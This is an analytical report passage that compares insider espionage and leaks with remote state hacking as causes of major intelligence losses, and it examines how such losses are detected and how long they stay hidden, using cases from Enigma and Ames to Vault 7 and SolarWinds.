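An insider who pleads guilty can also expose another. After Ana Montes pleaded guilty in 2002, she told the FBI about Marta Velazquez, the friend who had recruited her for Cuban intelligence in the 1980s. Velazquez resigned from her job at the US embassy in Guatemala that year and moved to Sweden, where she was safe from extradition. A grand jury indicted her in 2004, but the indictment stayed sealed until 2013, so PERSEREC's 2008 report could not include her.

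The Velazquez case shows that jurisdiction can also protect insiders. Eight of Herbig's subjects defected before prosecutors could try them, and Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013. But these people left behind names, work histories and colleagues, so the government could identify them publicly and researchers could count them even without a trial.

State intruders are harder to identify than insiders, and Herbig notes that it was usually impossible to determine for certain who was responsible for such thefts. When American investigators do identify someone, the suspect usually lives in the country that ordered the operation, which will not hand him over. Prosecutors can still indict him, but a federal trial cannot begin without the defendant, so the charges remain untested in court.

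In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking five American companies and a labour union. None of them is known to have appeared in an American court. In such a case, a company can describe a stolen design in general terms, but an intelligence agency would have to reveal what it had lost and perhaps how it had traced the intruder. With no defendant in custody, prosecutors have nobody to offer a plea bargain and little prospect of a conviction that would justify such disclosures.

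Prosecutors can sometimes reach hackers because of where they live or travel. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two Russian intelligence officers and two hackers over the theft of data from some 500 million Yahoo accounts. Only Karim Baratov, who lived in Canada, came before an American court, and he pleaded guilty. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan at the request of American prosecutors, who accused him of hacking universities' research on Covid-19 for a Chinese state security bureau.

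The case of Charles Eccleston suggests that prosecution depends more on a suspect's location than on the method used. After the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission laid him off, he offered a foreign embassy a plan to send infected e-mails to government employees in nuclear laboratories. He was planning a remote intrusion, but he was an American whom undercover FBI agents could approach, and he pleaded guilty in February 2016.

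Remote work has also created insiders who live abroad. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, by the American telecoms company Verizon, describes North Koreans who use stolen identities to get jobs in foreign firms. Local accomplices keep the employers' laptops running so that the workers seem to be in the right country. Verizon estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that these workers number in the low thousands, and says that most of the activity uncovered so far was aimed at earning wages. Police can arrest the accomplices, but the workers are about as hard to arrest as foreign hackers.

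None of the databases discussed here gives the share of charged state hackers who ever stand trial, which would directly measure the legal filter. The individual cases suggest that the share is low, but they do not show how low. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, found a similar shortage of figures when he studied Chinese espionage. His *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021) reports that Justice Department lawyers and outside researchers had offered many anecdotes but little or no verifiable data on the number of cases.

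### A larger database with the same gap

Nowrasteh responded by building his own database, which contains 1,485 identified spies who operated on American soil from 1990 to 2019. PERSEREC's last cohort, which covers most of the same period, has only 67 people. The databases differ so much in size mainly because he defined spying far more broadly and included foreigners.

He wanted to know how much espionage immigrants commit, so he recorded where each spy was born. He found 890 born abroad, 583 born in the United States and 12 of unknown origin. He left out hacking from abroad, satellites and intercepted signals because immigration policy cannot affect them. The database therefore includes foreign spies but, like PERSEREC's, excludes the foreign hackers that any comparison of insiders and remote intrusion would have to include.

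Much of the database also concerns weapons rather than secrets. The government was the victim in 83.3% of cases, and people who broke the arms-export law accounted for more than 65.7% of the offences against the government. Many of the 172 Mexican-born people in the database had mainly sold weapons to drug cartels and other criminal organisations. If each person corresponds to one offence, only about 420 of the 1,485 people committed some other offence against the government, and many of those would have had nothing to do with an intelligence agency.

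Nowrasteh defines his risk estimates as the chance that someone spied and was identified, which he puts at about one in 13.1 million a year for a native-born American. He also suggests that many Chinese spies are skilled scientists or engineers who get caught because they have little training in espionage and make amateurish mistakes. If he is right, a database of identified spies would overrepresent amateurs and underrepresent professionals, including the most capable insiders, just as it underrepresents foreign hackers. The database alone can't be used to estimate how many capable insiders are missing.

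### Why ordinary organisations report mostly outsiders

Verizon collects cases by breach rather than by culprit, so an incident can enter its data without an arrest or even a named suspect. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) defines a breach as an incident in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data. The report covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, drawn from incidents between October 2024 and November 2025. Almost a hundred contributors supply data, including incident-response firms, police forces and insurance brokers.

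| Breaches involving | All organisations | Public administration |
|---|---|---|
| External actors | 88% | 56% |
| Internal actors | 12% | 44% |

The overall split between internal and external breaches is almost the reverse of what a list of famous spies would suggest. Verizon's data mainly covers ordinary businesses facing criminals, and ransomware featured in 48% of all breaches. Verizon also collected data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns. In one, a gang used a single flaw in Oracle's business software to compromise more than 100 organisations. If each victim counts as a breach, that gang adds more than 100 external breaches to the total, whereas Ames, who spied on the CIA for nine years, would add one internal breach.

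Verizon also offers the simpler explanation that every organisation has more people outside it than inside. Insiders can therefore account for a small share of breaches even if each person with access poses a high risk. The share also does not measure damage, and Verizon warns that a malicious employee can occasionally do as much harm as an external attacker, or more, especially with privileged access.

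The figures for public administration look closer to the intelligence agencies' experience mostly because of clerical mistakes. Errors account for 31% of government breaches, and 88% of those errors involve sending information to the wrong person. Tax offices and benefits agencies send many letters, so they have many chances to make this mistake. If insiders made nearly all the errors, only about 13 of the insiders' 44 percentage points remain for other internal breaches. Excluding errors would then cut the insiders' share to about 19%.

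Most of the remaining breaches are not spying either. In 82% of the cases that Verizon calls misuse, employees mishandled data, for example by sending files through an unauthorised channel for convenience. They deliberately abused their access, usually for personal gain, in only 18%. If misuse makes up the remaining 13 points, such abuse accounts for two or three of every 100 government breaches. This estimate is rough because some breaches involve more than one kind of action, but recruited spies and leakers could make up only a small part of the 44%.

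Verizon urges caution about the government figures. They come from few contributors, which makes them more vulnerable to bias, and governments often have to report more kinds of incident than private companies do. A company may never report a misaddressed letter that a government office has to disclose. Some of the difference between 12% and 44% may therefore come from reporting rules.

Definitions also affect the split between internal and external actors. Verizon counts contractors as internal, as this report does, but treats former employees as external. Pelton, who had left the NSA before he sold its secrets, would therefore count as external, although he learned everything he sold as an insider.

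State-affiliated hackers appear in 35% of the government breaches, compared with nearly 15% across all sectors. Even a cautious reading gives several hundred such breaches of public bodies worldwide in little more than a year. Few of them would meet this report's test for a major loss, but a database built from American court cases would include almost none. The losses that matter most here are probably missing from Verizon's data too, in both columns of the table, because an intelligence agency that finds a spy or an intruder on a classified network has little reason to tell an insurer or an outside security firm.

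## What exposes a loss, and how long it stays hidden

Copying a secret leaves the original in place, so an agency can lose its most important files without noticing. A loss can be counted only after someone discovers it and someone makes it public, and years can pass between the two. The discovery may come from the thief's own publication, a defector, a suspicious colleague, an audit, a security company or a journalist. Most of these sources reveal one route of theft far better than the others.

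### Thieves who publish

Nearly all thefts by leakers must come to light, because leakers take documents in order to make them public. According to the House intelligence committee, Edward Snowden began downloading NSA documents in bulk in the summer of 2012. The Guardian published the first story based on them on 5 June 2013, and four days later Snowden named himself in a video from Hong Kong. Within about a year of the first large downloads, the NSA and the public knew that the documents had been taken and that Snowden, an insider, had taken them.

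Publication can reveal a leak without identifying the leaker. In 2017 The Intercept, an American news site, showed the government a copy of an NSA report on Russian hacking to check that it was genuine. An audit found that six people had printed the report and that only one of them, a contractor called Reality Winner, had been in e-mail contact with the site from her work computer. The audit identified her within days, but nobody would have run it if the document had not surfaced.

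Jack Teixeira's own posts took longer to expose him because his audience was small. He shared classified material in private online chat groups for about a year before copies spread and The New York Times reported on them in April 2023. Colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job. The Air Force's inspector general later found that some of them had deliberately failed to report everything they knew.

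Some hackers publish what they steal, usually for money, as ShinyHunters did with the FBI's staff records, but a state's hackers have as much reason to keep quiet as a recruited spy. Publication can also reveal a loss without revealing how the material got out, as it did with the Shadow Brokers.

### The theft the CIA did not notice

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it held hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, the unit that builds them, and named the collection Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), completed that October, called this the largest data loss in the agency's history. The task force concluded that an employee had taken the material in the spring of 2016, about a year before the CIA learned it was gone.

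The tools were on a software development network called DevLAN. Nobody monitored what its users did, and the servers kept too few records for a proper audit. Users shared administrators' passwords, and no effective controls stopped them from copying files to USB drives or other removable media. The unit had not separated most of its sensitive cyber weapons from one another, and old data stayed available indefinitely. It also had no plans for limiting the damage if the tools leaked.

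DevLAN had nonetheless passed its security certification and met all the CIA's requirements at the time. The agency had protected its main office network fairly early, but it let the units that ran separate "mission systems" decide whether and how to police themselves. The task force blamed resource choices and cultural resistance for the delay in extending monitoring to these systems. Frequent security reviews covered people with special privileges on the main network, but not the developers of the hacking tools. The task force also found that the CIA had failed to coordinate its response to warning signs about people with access. Its security, medical, personnel and counterintelligence offices did not always combine what they knew.

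Because the records were poor, the task force could say only that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, or 11.6 million to 2.2 billion pages. The task force studied what WikiLeaks had published to narrow down what it held. The published material came from a store of source code and an internal collaboration site. It included older versions of some tools, although newer versions that were easier to exploit sat in a better-protected folder. Because of that, and because the folder's several terabytes would have been harder to copy, the task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder. The CIA first learned of the theft from WikiLeaks' publication, which also gave it some of its best evidence of how much was taken.

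The task force wrote that if the employee had stolen the data for a hostile state and nobody had published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It said the same would be true for the vast majority of data on the CIA's mission systems. The task force was arguing for more monitoring, so it had a reason to stress how bad things were, but the agency had missed a huge theft for a year and learned of it from WikiLeaks.

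This admission implies that quiet thefts by insiders are undercounted, as hidden intrusions are, so correcting the record for intrusions alone would overstate hackers' share of the losses. Vault 7 counts as an insider loss in the table of 23 only because the insider chose publicity. If he had sold the files quietly, the table might include one fewer insider. The task force did not claim to know of any quiet insider thefts, so its report gives no basis for estimating how many there were. Its reasoning about undetected theft also applies to outsiders, since one who somehow reached an unmonitored system would also have gone unnoticed.

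The public learned of these failures because the government had someone to put on trial. Prosecutors introduced the task force's report as evidence in the case over the stolen tools. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, then obtained a redacted extract from the Justice Department and released it in 2020, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. Evidence can't become public this way when a foreign hacker never comes to court.

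### How recruited spies come to light

Many would-be spies give themselves away at the start. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, studied 139 Americans whom the government charged with spying during the Cold War or soon after it, and were amazed at how careless many of them were. Since 1976, at least 16 had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets. In every case the FBI found out, met the would-be spy and arrested him. One man threw a package of classified material over the embassy wall, and the Soviets, who thought it was a bomb, called the fire department. Another unknowingly told an off-duty policeman in a bar that he wanted to sell secrets to the Soviets.

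Among known spies who did not defect, the authorities caught 23% on their first attempt at spying between 1945 and 1977, and 38% from 1978 onwards. Taylor and Snow give much of the credit to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which set up a court to secretly approve wiretaps on suspected foreign agents. Before the act, attorneys general authorised such surveillance without a warrant, and courts sometimes rejected the evidence. The new court approved an average of 530 operations a year from 1980 to 1994, compared with 177 a year under the old system from 1965 to 1974.

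The rise from 23% to 38% may also reflect when the study ended. Skilled spies who began in the 1980s could easily have still been at work in 1996, which would leave too many incompetent spies in the later group. The article includes neither Ana Montes, who was spying when it appeared, nor Robert Hanssen, who was in the middle of a long pause and still undetected. Taylor and Snow worried that an especially sharp spy with good technique might be very hard to catch.

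Their appendix contains two quite different populations. A little over 40 of the 139 made a single attempt, and about as many kept going for five years or more. The longest career, that of an Army captain called Zoltan Szabo, lasted 22 years. Herbig's figures for all 209 people in the Pentagon-sponsored data show a similar divide if one leaves out those who never managed to pass anything on:

| Began spying | Passed information | Spied for five years or more | Share |
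|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 62 | 25 | 40% |
| 1980–1989 | 45 | 19 | 42% |
| 1990–2015 | 48 | 12 | 25% |

Between the first two cohorts, the share of spies with long careers fell among all known spies but not among those who passed secrets, shown in this table. The decline therefore came from the many failed attempts of the 1980s. The drop to 25% in the last cohort is larger, but some of its most successful spies may not have been caught yet.

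Hanssen avoided the mistakes that exposed the amateurs. He stopped spying for long periods, hid his name from the Russians and refused to meet them. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) dates his spying from November 1979, three years after he joined the FBI, to February 2001, two months before he had to retire. The FBI made it easier for him to stay hidden. According to CBS News' *FBI's Blind Eye Aided Spy*, the inspector general found that the bureau had few checks to track the secret documents he took, and that it was reluctant to suspect one of its own even while it was looking for a spy. The FBI eventually paid a former Russian intelligence officer for Moscow's file on its source, which included a recording of Hanssen's voice and a plastic bag with his fingerprints.

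Montes spied for Cuba for 16 years before she was caught. In 1996 a colleague at the Defense Intelligence Agency told a security officer that he suspected she was under Cuban influence. The officer interviewed her, she admitted nothing, and he dropped the matter. Four years later the officer heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington, and he remembered her. The colleague's report helped to catch her, but only after American intelligence had independently learned that such an agent existed.

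Friendly services often supply leads that expose spies. The FBI tipped off the Canadians about Jeffrey Delisle, who had been selling secrets to Russia for about four years. German press reports say that a partner service found a BND document in Russian hands, which led investigators to Carsten Linke. Such tips can expose spies who have made no visible mistake at home, but they depend on a source inside the opposing service.

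An agency may also know about a spy but be unable to say so. During the early Cold War, American codebreakers read Soviet messages that identified Julius Rosenberg as an atomic spy. Prosecutors did not use them at his trial because that would have revealed that the United States could read them. As Taylor and Snow point out, the NSA released the messages only in July 1995, more than four decades after his execution.

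Family members have been as useful as foreign sources in exposing losses. John Walker had been selling the Navy's cipher keys for about 17 years when his former wife reported him to the FBI. She knew about the spying from their marriage, and monitoring the Navy's computers would not have given investigators the same information.

Police sometimes find a spy while they are looking for something else. British officers who searched the home of the jihadist publisher Babar Ahmad found Hassan Abujihaad's battle-group plans on a password-protected floppy disk, along with notes on the weak points in the ships' defences. Herbig reports that a separate arrest in Illinois then led investigators to Abujihaad's former roommate. The roommate said that Abujihaad had burst into tears when he heard of Ahmad's arrest and soon began destroying his videos and e-mails. The FBI arrested Abujihaad in March 2007,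 about six years after the planned voyage.

### Who notices an intrusion

A hacker has no colleagues at the agency to report him, and no former spouse within the FBI's reach. But he leaves traces on computers, and people outside the agency often find them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives the latest figures on dwell time, the period between a break-in and its detection. The report is based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by the Google-owned security company in 2025.

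| Incidents investigated in 2025 | Dwell time |
|---|---|
| All, median | 14 days (11 in 2024) |
| Cyber espionage, median | 122 days |
| North Korean IT workers, median | 122 days |
| BRICKSTORM back door, average | 393 days |

Hackers plant BRICKSTORM on firewalls, routers and similar equipment that ordinary security software does not cover. These devices have little storage and leave investigators few traces to examine (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Many organisations also delete their logs after 90 days, so when they find an intruder who has been inside for a year, they may be unable to tell how he got in or what he took.

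Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% the year before. Someone outside told them in 34%, and the attackers did in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, the attackers revealed the intrusion 44% of the time, since they have to contact the victim to demand a ransom. Spies have no reason to reveal themselves, so detecting espionage has to depend more on the victims and on outside help.

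The North Korean workers count as insiders because their employers hired them. Mandiant timed them in the same way as intruders, and the medians were identical. This is weak evidence about losses at intelligence agencies, because most of the known workers were after wages and Mandiant's clients are mostly ordinary organisations. Dwell time also covers only intrusions that someone eventually detected, so the median leaves out hackers who left unnoticed, however long they stayed.

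The breach of Belgium's state security service, the VSSE, shows how much an agency can depend on its suppliers. The VSSE filtered external e-mail with a device made by the American company Barracuda. SecurityWeek reported that Barracuda discovered attacks on these devices on 18 May 2023, and that the attacks had hit hundreds of organisations. In June, the VSSE reported its own breach to its oversight committee. The Belgian publications Knack and Datanews first reported the breach that year, and federal prosecutors opened an inquiry in November. According to The Brussels Times' *Belgian intelligence loses private data to Chinese hackers*, the scale became public only in 2025, when the newspaper Le Soir revealed that hackers had taken about 10% of the service's incoming and outgoing e-mail.

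The stolen messages went through a server used for contacts with prosecutors, police and ministries, so they reportedly contained no classified information. But staff and applicants had also used the server to send identity documents and CVs to the personnel department while the service was trying to almost double its workforce. The VSSE could not work out which messages the hackers had taken. According to Belga's *Chinese hackers gained access to Belgian state security emails*, the justice minister told parliament that the service was assuming the hackers had compromised every e-mail from 4 February 2021 to 31 May 2023.

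The length of the intrusion is less certain than these dates suggest. Barracuda's investigation dated the first attacks to October 2022 (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023, *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor*). The hackers may have entered the VSSE's device then and read messages stored on it since 2021, or they may have started earlier than Barracuda realised. The breach therefore stayed hidden for between seven months and a little over two years.

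SolarWinds came to light in a similar way. FireEye, a security company that owned Mandiant at the time, had installed the infected update, and it discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own network. It had no special access to the government departments the hackers were spying on. Once FireEye found the back door, every other customer could look for it.

Broad hacking campaigns are easier to discover than an attack on a single target. When hackers use the same flaw against hundreds of organisations, one alert victim or supplier can expose the whole campaign. If they write a tool for one agency's network and use it nowhere else, probably only that agency has a chance of noticing, and it can keep what it finds secret. The public record therefore probably overrepresents broad campaigns relative to carefully targeted intrusions.

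### When the attacker's side tells the story

In the summer of 2014, hackers from the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, got into the computer network of Cozy Bear, a Russian group that had been attacking governments and companies since 2010. The network was in a university building near Red Square. According to de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, the hackers also took over the security camera in the corridor outside the group's room and used it to photograph everyone who entered. They compared the pictures with those of known Russian spies and concluded that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, was directing the group.

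That November the Dutch saw the Russians preparing to attack the US State Department and warned the Americans. For 24 hours the FBI and the NSA kept cutting the hackers' connections while the Dutch told them where the controlling servers were. The Dutch had detected the attack through their own intrusion into the Russian service, much as a human source in Moscow exposed Hanssen. This suggests that an agency with a human source or technical access inside a rival service can learn about remote thefts as well as betrayals by insiders.

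There is no public sign that the Russians detected the Dutch. According to de Volkskrant, American officials who wanted to prove that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election told reporters about a "western ally" with remarkable access. The deputy director of the NSA had also spoken in March 2017 about watching the attackers change their methods. De Volkskrant and the television programme Nieuwsuur published the full story in January 2018, relying on six American and Dutch sources. By then the access had ended. De Volkskrant reported that it had lasted between one and two and a half years, while Satter and Corder of the Associated Press summarised the Dutch reports as saying at least a year.

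The Dutch services were furious that the leaks had exposed their methods, and they became more cautious about sharing intelligence. If American officials had not had a political reason to talk, this intrusion might never have become public. The count of 23 includes it because the attacker's partners leaked it, and would omit similar operations that allies kept secret.

The Crypto AG operation stayed hidden for decades. The CIA and West German intelligence bought the company in 1970, and governments in more than 100 countries used its rigged cipher machines. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the operation going until 2018.

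Clues emerged along the way. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the NSA had rigged the machines, but the company denied the allegations and many governments kept buying from it. The details became public only in February 2020, when The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published them after obtaining classified American and German histories of the operation.

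The victims had little chance of finding the weakness themselves, because a rigged cipher machine works normally and eavesdropping on a radio signal leaves no trace at the sender's end. As with the Dutch operation, the proof came from the side that had benefited. Of all the routes, this sort of technical compromise may be the least likely to be disclosed, which would help explain why the table of 23 major losses contains no confirmed example.

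### Time hidden, case by case

The table below covers all 19 losses with a clear single route, plus Crypto AG for comparison. Years hidden are counted from the first known theft until the victim learned of the loss or identified the spy, except for the Dutch operation and Crypto AG, where the count ends at public exposure. Many figures are approximate, and the dates for Linke come from prosecutors' allegations.

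| Case | Route | Years hidden | Channel of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Insider, spy | 17 | Former wife |
| Pollard | Insider, spy | 1.5 | Colleague |
| Ames | Insider, spy | 8 | CIA and FBI investigation |
| Hanssen | Insider, spy | 21 | Source with a Russian file |
| Montes | Insider, spy | 16 | Intelligence on Cuba, and a colleague |
| Delisle | Insider, spy | 4 | Tip from the FBI |
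| Linke | Insider, spy | Under 1 | Tip from a partner service |
| Martin | Insider, hoarder | 20 | Investigation into the Shadow Brokers |
| Manning | Insider, leaker | Under 1 | Publication, and an online acquaintance |
| Snowden | Insider, leaker | 1 | Publication |
| Vault 7 | Insider, leaker | 1 | Publication |
| Teixeira | Insider, leaker | 1 | Online posts, then the press |
| OPM | Remote | 1 | OPM's security staff |
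| SolarWinds | Remote | 1 | Security company |
| Salt Typhoon | Remote | 1–2 | Government and industry investigators |
| VSSE | Remote | 0.6–2.3 | Supplier |
| Dutch operation | Remote | 3.5 | American leaks, then the press |
| FBI surveillance records | Remote | Unknown | FBI staff |
| FBI staff records | Remote | Unknown | The thieves |
| Crypto AG | Technical | 50 | Leaked official histories |

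All 12 insider losses first came to light because people talked, published or sold a file, not through routine monitoring of computers. Technical staff at the victim, a supplier or another organisation exposed five of the seven remote intrusions. Better monitoring could therefore change the known proportions of insider losses and remote intrusions even if the actual thefts stayed the same. Extending monitoring to systems like DevLAN would reveal more insiders, and keeping logs for longer would reveal more intruders.

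Insiders lead remote intruders by 12 to seven in the full count, but four leakers inflate that lead because they were always going to be found out. Excluding them and the gang that advertised its theft of the FBI's staff records leaves only thieves who tried to stay hidden. Among these, insiders still lead, but only by eight to six. With numbers this small, one new case of each kind would matter.

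The seven recruited spies stayed hidden for a median of eight years, while none of the five intrusions with a known starting date stayed hidden for more than about three and a half. If that median is typical, half of the spies who began in 2018 and will eventually be caught are still undiscovered in 2026. The apparent shift from insiders to intruders since 2020 should therefore shrink as more spies are discovered.

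Old intrusions may be less likely than old spy cases to come to light years later. A spy's file can stay in a foreign archive for decades until a defector sells it, and a former wife can decide to report him at any time. The logs that show a hacker's activity may be deleted after 90 days, although his own service keeps records that someone could leak. On this evidence, leaks and extortion have the highest disclosure rates, followed by broad hacking campaigns. Recruited spies probably come next, since so many people can give them away, and targeted state intrusions and technical compromises come last. The order of those last three is a judgement from a handful of cases, and the Vault 7 task force's admission is a good reason not to assume that quiet insiders are much easier to find than quiet hackers.

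## Cases where the route was misjudged or never settled

When an agency finds its agents dead or its files on the internet, the evidence may fit several routes. Investigators have to decide whether to suspect their colleagues, their equipment or a run of unrelated mistakes. Some have decided wrongly, and others have never reached an answer.

### Enigma: Germany blames spies and radar

In the Second World War the German armed forces encrypted their radio messages with Enigma, a cipher machine they thought nobody could break. The Allies read many of the messages, so the loss was mainly a technical compromise. The case is too old for the count of losses since 1985, but historians can now compare what the Germans believed with what the Allies were doing.

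The Germans got their first warning in 1939, when they found decrypted German messages among captured Polish papers, according to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a secret study that the NSA declassified in 2007. Polish prisoners confirmed that a team in Warsaw had been reading Enigma, but none of them explained how. German experts thought that an attack would have needed a special machine or a very long punch-card calculation, and they doubted that the Poles had managed it. The Germans tightened the procedures for setting up Enigma and went on using it.

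Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, grew suspicious in September 1941, when Allied convoys began to evade his patrols. On 27 September a British submarine surprised two U-boats at a remote refuelling point off the Cape Verde Islands. Dönitz told the naval staff that the cause was either a compromised cipher or treason. A Naval Submarine League digest of research by the historian Timothy Mulligan describes how the staff dealt with the evidence.

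| Evidence | The naval staff's explanation |
|---|---|
| A British message placed U-boats in the South Atlantic while they were still on their way | Direction-finding, sightings and a recent sinking |
| A British submarine appeared at the refuelling point | Reconnaissance, since a trap would have needed more than one vessel |
| The British had captured a supply ship and a U-boat | The crews had time to destroy the most important codebooks |
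| British shipping orders seemed to match the U-boats' patrols | Sightings, air reconnaissance and good staff work |

Each explanation was plausible by itself, but the staff judged the incidents one at a time, and a broken cipher could have explained the whole pattern. By that October the British were reading U-boat messages about 26 hours after transmission, helped by a machine and cipher documents they had seized from German vessels earlier in the year. The staff was right to worry about captured material but underestimated what the British could do with it.

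The staff also warned that it could not rule out betrayal because too many people had access to the ciphers. The navy restricted Triton, its new cipher for the Atlantic U-boats, to eight commands and six flotillas, and Triton then defeated the Allied codebreakers until December 1942. Because the navy changed the cipher and tightened access at the same time, the Germans could not tell from the improvement whether they had fixed a weak cipher or stopped a leak.

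In August 1943 a German agent in the US Navy Department reported that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. The German naval staff's war diary called a similar report from an agent in America very improbable. Ratcliff found in *Search for Security* that the German navy's investigators used flawed methods and dismissed rather obvious signs. They blamed Allied agents and, above all, Allied radar and other ways of locating ships. According to *Misplaced trust in signal security*, a 2007 Times Higher Education review of Ratcliff's book on the subject, the Germans did little about the agent's warning.

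The Germans were most alarmed in March 1944, after the Allies had sunk two supply ships in the Indian Ocean within about a month. According to *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a chapter of a history by American naval codebreakers, within two days the Germans began sending out emergency cipher settings based on crew members' names. These could defeat an enemy who had stolen the normal settings, but not one who could work out settings mathematically. The codebreakers also considered how the evidence would have looked to the Germans. Between September 1943 and March 1944, U-boats reported Allied forces at 21 of 48 major U-boat rendezvous. That was often enough to cause alarm, but irregular enough for the Germans to attribute it to patrols.

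The codebreakers saw no evidence in German naval traffic, even at the surrender, that the navy had thought codebreaking possible. Meyer gives the Germans more credit. In 1944 a young naval lieutenant showed that an attacker could recover an Enigma key by correctly guessing 50 letters of a message. The army was studying attacks by machine, but it was also studying treachery. It calculated that a disloyal cipher clerk could betray a day's key by choosing five message settings agreed in advance, and that supervisors would not notice. *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) calls the German assessments "partly right but mostly wrong". The cipher's designers did not accept that the Allies had broken it until the British government announced it in 1974.

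### Ames: the CIA looks for a technical cause

The CIA made nearly the opposite mistake. In 1985 and 1986 it learned that the Soviet Union had recalled or arrested one after another of the agency's best sources. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) traces the almost nine-year search for a cause.

Within months, a KGB defector's information led the CIA to Edward Lee Howard, a former employee who then escaped to the Soviet Union. Howard had known about some of the lost agents but not others, so by the end of 1985 the division that ran Soviet operations knew that he could not have caused all the losses.

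The CIA next suspected that the KGB had penetrated its communications with the field, either by technical means or through a person. It tested whether the KGB would react and saw no response. A senior official then reviewed the cases and concluded that each agent could have been caught because of problems specific to his case. The agency's counterintelligence officers also wrongly took the number of arrests as evidence against a source inside the CIA, because they believed the KGB would never endanger such a source by arresting everyone he named at once. Ames later said his handlers regretted making the arrests all at once, but believed their political leaders felt they had little choice.

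In December 1986 Clayton Lonetree, a Marine who had guarded the US embassy in Moscow, confessed to a relationship with the KGB. Another guard said Lonetree had let Soviet officers into the building, where they might have read the CIA's files. Investigators spent months on this theory before most gave it up in August 1987. Ames, by then in Rome, wrote to the KGB that the affair would divert attention from him.

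The KGB worked to keep the CIA confused. It spread the claim that Howard was to blame, and it made some arrested agents appear to be free and well. In June 1988 one of its officers told the CIA that five of the lost cases had failed through poor spycraft. CIA analysts spent much of the next two years trying to decide whether to believe him.

By July 1988 the CIA had concluded that it had lost 16 recruited sources in 1985 and 1986. Howard had certainly known about three of them and might have known about seven more, but he could not have known about the other six. By the autumn of 1989 the investigators still had not agreed whether the cause was human or technical.

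In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames, who had seemed short of money before his posting to Rome, was now living well beyond his salary. An investigator found that Ames had bought a $540,000 house with no recorded mortgage. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, nobody took over his work, and his superiors gave him other leads when he returned. The investigator had recently spent a year on another employee whose unexplained money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance, and Ames was telling people that his wife's family was rich. The FBI arrested Ames in February 1994.

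The CIA never ruled out a traitor. It interviewed employees who had known about the lost cases and investigated some of them, but it assigned few people to the problem. A presidential advisory board had already criticised the Soviet division for failing "to think the unthinkable" about its own officers in the Howard case.

### China: a convicted officer and a suspect system

The CIA's sources in China began to disappear in the last weeks of 2010, and the losses continued until the end of 2012. The Irish Times' *China stifled US spying by killing at least 12 CIA informants*, which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that American investigators were bitterly divided. Some were convinced that a mole had betrayed the sources, while others believed that China had hacked the covert system the CIA used to communicate with them. DW's *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'* (2017)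 mentions a third view, that careless spy work had given the sources away.

The mole hunt centred on Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer whom the FBI had been investigating since about 2012. Officials still disagreed about whether he or a hacked system was responsible when the bureau arrested him in January 2018, according to *Ex-CIA Officer Suspected of Compromising Chinese Informants is Arrested* (Goldman, 2018).

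Seven months later, former officials told Foreign Policy, for *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018), why they thought the communications system was the more likely cause. They said the Chinese had moved quickly and had always detained the right people, which access to the communications would explain. The argument has some force, but an accurate list of names from a mole would also explain this.

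Lee pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give China national defence information and received a 19-year prison sentence. The plea established that a former insider had agreed to spy for China, but not that he had named the agents who died. He had left the CIA in 2007, so he may not have known about anyone it recruited later.

Both explanations could be true. The case would be mixed if Lee exposed a few agents, or described how the CIA kept in touch with them, and Chinese technicians found the rest. If the system alone was at fault, the loss would be a technical compromise, or a remote intrusion if the Chinese broke into the CIA's computers. A researcher who relied on convictions would probably code it as an insider case even then, because Lee went to prison.

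The count combines the Chinese losses with similar ones in Iran. Reporters mainly blame the communications system for the Iranian losses, and Lee is not known to have been involved in them. If the row were split in two, the Chinese losses would therefore still be listed as unknown, and the Iranian losses might become the table's first technical compromise.

### Pho: one loss and four coding rules

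The loss in the Nghia Pho case is hard to classify, though its outline is fairly clear. Pho, a developer in the NSA's hacking unit, took classified material home between 2010 and 2015. He pleaded guilty in 2017 to keeping it without permission, and said he had wanted to work in the evenings to improve his performance reviews.

American newspapers reported that year that Russian hackers had taken NSA files from an employee's home computer, with the help of antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. Later reports identified the employee as Pho. Kaspersky denied helping Russian intelligence. It said its software had detected NSA hacking tools on an American computer and copied them for analysis, and that the company had then deleted the copies. It also said pirated software had infected the same computer with a back door that would have let other hackers in. Pho's plea covers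 only what he took home, so no court has tested any of these accounts.

The table recodes Pho under four rules and leaves the other 22 losses unchanged. The two losses of unknown route stay unknown throughout.

| Rule | Pho's route | Insider | Remote | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
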